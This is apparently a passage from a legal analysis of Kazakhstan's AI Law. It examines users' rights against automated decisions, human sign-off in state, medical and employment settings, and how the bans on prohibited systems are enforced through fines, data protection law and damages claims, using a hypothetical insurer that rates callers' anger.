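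The Russian text of Article 9 protects a person's free will in the decisions that person takes (*v prinyatii im resheniy*), which is narrower than a right to have a human decide one's case. It therefore applies more to a customer's choice of loan than to a bank's decision whether to lend. A company that hid the "decline" button in an AI-driven sales chat could breach Article 9, but a bank probably would not breach it merely by letting software reject applications. In practice, the article will mostly support other provisions, such as the ban on manipulation and the user's right to refuse to deal with an AI system.

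### The person affected by a decision

Someone who wants to challenge an automated decision must first establish whether they are a "user". The first bill would have given "every individual" subject to AI-assisted decisions the right to learn how the automated processing worked, its possible consequences, how to object and how to protect their rights. Article 7(2) as enacted gives this right only to "the user" about whom such decisions are taken. Parliament also narrowed the definition of a user. The bill included people who used a system or its results, but Article 1 as enacted includes only those who use the system.

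If a company uses an AI system to score job applicants, the company is the user because it uses the system for a task. An applicant who emails her CV does not use the system herself, so Article 7(2) gives her no rights, even though she has the most to lose from a bad score. If she had answered questions from the company's recruitment chatbot, she could argue that she was a user too. It makes little sense for her rights to depend on this, since the effect on her is the same.

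Article 16 of Kazakhstan's enacted law gives only users three rights that the first bill lacked. They have a right to an explanation of results. They may also ask which data the system based a decision on, within the limits of the user agreement, personal data law and commercial secrecy. Finally, they may refuse to interact with an AI system unless a statute makes the interaction compulsory.

The right to refuse is limited because the law does not require owners to offer a human alternative. A customer who refuses to talk to a bank's AI system may have no person to talk to instead. The right would be more useful against a public body that had to provide the service anyway. The rights to an explanation and to information are also a problem for the job applicant, because both depend on a user agreement and she never had one.

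### Automated processing of personal data

The personal data law fills much of this gap, because it protects the person whose data is processed, whether or not that person uses the system. The accompanying law added Article 19-1 to it, which prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights and legitimate interests, unless the person consents or a statute provides for it. Those who process the data must explain the procedure and its possible consequences, let the person object, and explain how the person can protect their rights. They have three working days to consider an objection and report the result. The person can then appeal against what they did or failed to do.

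The Institute of Parliamentarism had complained that the draft AI law gave a right to object without a procedure, a deadline or a way to correct wrong decisions. Article 19-1 partly addresses this complaint by providing a deadline and an appeal, but it has no rule on correction.

If software alone rejected the job applicant, she could try to rely on Article 19-1. The company might reply that she had no right to the job, so no right of hers had changed. She would do better to argue that she had a legitimate interest in fair consideration. The company could avoid the argument by putting a consent box on its application form. It would still have to explain the procedure and let her object, but Article 19-1 does not require a human to consider the objection. The company could run her CV through the same software again and send her the same answer within three days. The article also does not suspend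 the decision while the objection is pending, so the company could fill the post before it replied.

Whether Article 19-1 applies also depends on the definition of automated processing, which covers only processing that excludes the participation of the owner, the operator and any third party. The definition does not require that participation to be meaningful. If a recruiter clicked "confirm" on a list of two hundred rejections without opening a single CV, the company could claim that a person had taken part and that the article did not apply. A court could hold that a click is not participation in the *processing*, but the text offers little guidance on this point.

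The Digital Code adds some protection. Article 5(3) requires automated decisions that affect people's rights to be transparent and non-discriminatory, and to leave "the digital environment user" able to exercise control. That term may cover the applicant, who applied by email. Moore Kazakhstan also lists a right to "request a review" among the Code's new rights concerning personal data. This would help her more if a person had to carry out the review.

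### Human sign-off in the state, medicine and work

The government's assurance about state systems goes further than the law. Dmitry Mun, vice-minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, told the Senate at the same sitting that these systems do not take independent decisions "without a person's signature". His ministry reviews the specification, purpose and budget of every new state information system, and he said it uses this review to ensure that a person takes the final decision. His example was the tax authorities, which have used risk-management systems for seven or eight years. Machine-learning algorithms select cases, which officials then check.

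The AI Law does not contain this requirement, so a later minister could relax the practice without going back to parliament. The tax example also shows that an algorithm can affect people before anyone signs. Mun acknowledged that a business or citizen on such a list may receive a notice asking for more information. Error rates make human checks more important. According to Mun, the AI assistants that the ministry built with state bodies answered correctly 80 to 85 percent of the time.

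Sign-off by an official can also weaken the citizen's protection, because processing that involves an official may no longer count as automated, and the citizen may then lose the right to object under Article 19-1. Article 9(4) of the Digital Code partly remedies this by requiring state bodies to ensure "transparency, openness and motivation" in decisions they take with digital technologies. "Motivation" probably means giving reasons.

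A bill that would set safety requirements for medical AI passed its first reading in parliament on 25 November 2026, and under it doctors would remain responsible for diagnoses and treatment decisions, according to Pokidaev (2026) in *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. The bill has two more readings to go. More than 700 medical facilities already use AI. One system, Cerebra, looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and has analysed scans from more than 23,500 patients since September 2025. Under rules that the health ministry drafted in May, such systems would also have to pass clinical tests of their accuracy, and approved ones would go on a register.

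Keeping doctors responsible would place these tools in the low-autonomy class, where a person always makes the final choice. However, it would not ensure that doctors have the time or knowledge to disagree with the system. A district hospital doctor who sees a stroke warning at night may have little basis for questioning it, but would still be responsible for the result. Clinical testing addresses this problem more directly because it reduces how often doctors need to overrule the system.

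For employment, the commitment to human control is in the Astana Tripartite Declaration, not a statute. Representatives of state bodies, employers and trade unions signed it at a forum on digital labour, and in October 2026 the newspaper *Vremya* reported it as approved "rules" for using AI in production (Slegina, 2026, *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве*). The declaration affirms people's unconditional right to take the final decisions that affect workers, which is a clearer commitment to human decision-making than anything in the AI Law. It would cover the recruiter with two hundred rejections if it extended to job applicants. But a declaration is not a legal act, so a worker dismissed by an algorithm could not win a case on it alone. Employers and unions could give the commitment legal force by writing it into their collective agreements.

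## How the bans are enforced

Suppose an insurance company in Almaty runs software that rates how angry callers sound, without asking for their consent. Nobody may operate this software in Kazakhstan because it has a prohibited capability. Enforcing the ban depends largely on the company, because the AI Law relies on owners and holders to classify their own systems, look for risks and stop any system that breaks the rules.

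### Risk classes and the duty to act

Article 17(1) of Kazakhstan's AI Law defines three risk classes by what would happen if a system malfunctioned or stopped working. A minimal-risk system would hardly affect its users if it failed. If a medium-risk system failed, it could make users' work less effective or cause them moral harm or financial loss. If a high-risk system failed, it could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. This section uses the text of Articles 17(1) and 20 from before the June 2026 amendments.

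If the anger-rating software crashed, the insurer's managers would lose only a report, so the company could reasonably class it as minimal-risk. The software could still be prohibited, because the risk class is based on the damage a failure would cause, and a prohibited system often does harm when it works as intended. A list of high-risk systems would therefore be of little help to a regulator looking for prohibited ones.

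The insurer's yearly risk review under Article 18 should still reveal the problem, since the product's whole purpose is to rate anger. The company must then act immediately to prevent and minimise damage and protect people's rights, if necessary by suspending the system or shutting it down. This duty begins as soon as the company identifies a risk of a prohibited capability, so it may not wait for a complaint. The Senate added the duty to prevent damage, which for the insurer means switching off the ratings or obtaining consent before the next call.

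Article 18 does not require the company to report its findings to the ministry or the callers. If the company said nothing and carried on, outsiders might never find out.

### Who has to undergo an audit

An audit under Article 20 must check for prohibited capabilities and unlawful use of training data, but few systems have to undergo one. The AI Law expressly requires an audit only when an owner or holder wants a high-risk system placed on a list of trusted systems, and the consultancy EY also describes the audit as a requirement for applicants. State bodies compile these lists for their own sectors and publish them online. Private auditors carry out the audits under a June 2018 ministerial order on audits of information systems.

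Khamidullina and Greshnikov, of the law firm AEQUITAS, write that an audit is also mandatory for high-risk systems classed as critical information and communications infrastructure. The law's text only weakly supports this, because Article 17(1) treats such systems like state systems "in terms of compliance with information security requirements" and does not mention an audit. A security test could check whether hackers can get into a system without checking whether it detects emotions. If other legislation requires a full audit of such a system, Article 20(2) adds the check for prohibited capabilities. The owner of an AI system that helps run a power grid would be wise to plan for an audit.

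The insurer's software is not high-risk, so it needs no audit and could not join a trusted list. An owner who knew of a prohibited capability would also be unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

### Article 641-1 and its fines

The AI Law leaves penalties to other statutes. Law No. 232-VIII, which the president signed on the same day according to the Senate's record of the bill, amended the Code of Administrative Offences. The new Article 641-1 contains two offences, which EY summarises as follows:

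- An owner or holder fails to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them.
- An owner or holder fails to manage the risks of a high-risk system, and this harms people's health or well-being, creates or spreads prohibited or false information, leads to discrimination or human rights violations, or causes other harm. The offence applies only if the conduct is not a crime.

The draft that the Institute of Parliamentarism reviewed applied the risk-management offence to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It also referred to "prohibited information". The Institute wanted to change this to "false information", because prohibited information, such as a state secret, can be true. Parliament appears to have kept "prohibited" and added "false". Ulitin, in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the article more loosely, extending the first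 offence to users and presenting the second as liability for any harm from AI use. EY's summary is closer to the draft's wording and is probably more reliable.

Ulitin gives the fines in MCI and tenge. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate of 26 November 2026 from The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* page.

| Offender | First offence | Repeat offence within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge, about $141) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge, about $283) |
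| Small businesses and non-profits | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge, about $189) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge, about $471) |
| Medium-sized businesses | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge, about $283) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge, about $660) |
| Large businesses | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge, about $943) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge, about $1,886) |

Under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company that engages in a prohibited AI practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the Kazakh fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses. They expect banks, telecoms operators and digital platforms to worry more about their reputations than about the fines.

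QazMonitor's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling* reported in January 2026 that large companies that reoffend may also have their AI systems suspended or banned. Neither EY nor Ulitin mentions this penalty. If the report is right, a large company that reoffends risks a much heavier penalty than the $1,886 fine.

### A prohibited system that has harmed no one

gov.kz's *Administrative offence* defines an administrative offence as an act for which the Code of Administrative Offences itself provides liability. An older English edition of the Code adds that only the Code can determine offences and penalties, and that any doubt about guilt counts in favour of the accused. Breaking one of the bans can therefore lead to an administrative penalty only if the Code contains a matching offence, and the same applies to the Law's principles.

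Article 641-1, as EY summarises it, does not make it an offence to create or operate a prohibited system. The insurer is breaking the AI Law, but the article provides no fine for it. The labelling offence does not apply because an anger score does not imitate a person or an event, and the risk-management offence does not apply because the software is not high-risk and nobody has proved any harm.

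A prosecutor could answer that the listed kinds of harm include discrimination and human rights violations, so using a banned capability on people may itself be the harm. This argument would be stronger against a camera system that sorted people by ethnicity to refuse them entry than against anger scores that no manager read. In both cases the prosecutor would also have to show that the system was high-risk, and the owner assigns the risk class. An owner can assign the wrong class, but this would be hard to prove for software whose failure would affect almost nobody.

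### Personal data and criminal law

Data protection law is a more promising route. Article 79 of the Code of Administrative Offences penalises the unlawful collection or processing of personal data, and the authorities do not have to prove harm. If the insurer told callers that it was recording them for quality control and then analysed their emotions, it used their data for a purpose they had not agreed to. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that case law on personal data breaches is well developed, unlike case law on AI, and that courts frequently hold companies liable.

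Breaches of the fourth ban, on unlawful data handling, can be punished under the penalties for misusing personal data. So can breaches of the other bans when the system also misuses personal data. These penalties don't apply if the data processing is lawful. For example, a bank whose customers have validly agreed to the analysis of their repayment history may still breach the ban on social scoring, but it would be hard to find an offence to charge it with.

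The June 2026 amendments give the authorities more information about who processes data. According to Astana Hub, a large operator's notice must list the data it processes, its protection measures, the location of its database and any transfers abroad. In Astana Hub's summary, the notice does not have to cover what software infers from the data, so even if the insurer were large enough to need one, it could list call recordings without mentioning anger scores. A new state register of data security breaches would not reveal the scoring either, because it records access by unauthorised outsiders, not a company's misuse of its own data.

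The penalty for a forbidden output may come from the law that prohibits it. Article 456-2 of the Code, for example, penalises spreading false information. The Institute of Parliamentarism warned that this article overlapped with Article 641-1 and that an owner could be punished under both. It proposed that whoever initiated the publication should be liable under Article 456-2.

Parliament did not create a separate crime of operating a prohibited system when it passed the AI Law. According to the Senate's transcript, the Mazhilis deputy Smyshlyaeva said criminal liability was left until later because changes to the Criminal Code required a separate bill and because deepfakes were hard to detect automatically unless someone complained. She added that most countries punish what people do with a deepfake, such as fraud, rather than making one. Kazakhstan's fraud article already treated the use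 of information systems as an aggravating circumstance. She considered that term too narrow for AI, and deputies had proposed a broader one in another bill.

Article 147 of the Criminal Code already covers unlawful processing of personal data that causes substantial harm to someone's rights or lawful interests. Using AI to rate someone's anger a few times against their wishes would probably not cause substantial harm.

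### Claims for damages

Under Article 24, the Civil Code governs claims for damages, but it has no special rules for harm caused by AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect courts to apply the general rules on fault and causation, which are hard to satisfy when the harm comes from what a model has learned.

A victim of a prohibited system would be in a somewhat better position, because running the system is itself unlawful and the fault lies in the decision to run it, not in how the model learned. An insurer that bought a product advertised as measuring anger could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the result. Khamidullina and Greshnikov also give examples of fault in an owner's own decisions, such as failing to check a system for bias against the company's customers or collecting training data unlawfully.

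Causation would be harder to prove. A caller whose premium rose after an angry call would have to show that the score, rather than her claims history, raised it. She would need the insurer's records, but like the job applicant, she may not count as a user with a right to ask for them. Missing records could also hurt the insurer. Khamidullina and Greshnikov warn that a company without proper documentation and logs may struggle to defend itself in court. If she lost no money because of the score, she could at most claim for moral harm.

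Khamidullina and Greshnikov would go further and make developers strictly liable for design defects, including missing safeguards and built-in bias. Claimants would still have to prove causation, but not fault. They would also limit ordinary users' liability when the developer failed to build in basic safeguards.

Insurance could help ensure that victims are paid. The Senate's amendment allows other statutes to make it compulsory, but in June 2026 Khamidullina and Greshnikov were still recommending that businesses buy it voluntarily. Even with insurance, the caller would have the same difficulty proving a claim.

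### Services based abroad

The case becomes harder if the insurer rents the anger-rating software online from a foreign company. The ban applies to creating and operating systems "on the territory" of Kazakhstan, and the insurer arguably operates the software there. But Article 641-1 punishes owners and holders, and a company with just an online account is probably a user.

The AI Law is difficult to apply to foreign owners, as the Institute of Parliamentarism warned. The older English edition of the Code of Administrative Offences is more flexible, since it treats an offence as committed in Kazakhstan if someone began, continued or completed it there. A foreign company that showed users in Kazakhstan misleading, unlabelled deepfakes could arguably fall under the Code. The fine would be hard to collect, because the AI Law does not require foreign providers to register or appoint a local representative.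 A company with no office or assets in the country could ignore it.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that data protection law restricts sending users' data to foreign platforms without proper consent, so the authorities can still pursue the insurer under that law. The foreign supplier might then lose customers in Kazakhstan even if no authority there fined it.

### Supervision and practice in 2026

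Article 13 gives the ministry responsible for AI "control and supervisory functions" but does not specify how it should use them. The AI Law does not include a right to inspect a model or a power to order a shutdown, so an inspector would need to find these powers in other legislation.

The ministry must issue detailed rules, including a list of the documents that owners have to keep, criteria for what counts as an AI system, a procedure for the trusted lists, and rules on machine-readable forms. The document list matters most for the bans because it determines what an inspector can expect to find in a company's files. The AI Law does not require the ministry to publish a test for prohibited capabilities, but the ministry could do so under its general power to issue rules on AI.

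There are no known public reports of inspections, fines or court cases under the AI Law in 2026, though a fine of $141 could easily have gone unreported. The first fines will probably be for unlabelled deepfakes, because anyone can see that a warning is missing and the authorities only have to show that the deepfake could mislead people. The insurer's callers, by contrast, cannot tell that software is rating their anger.
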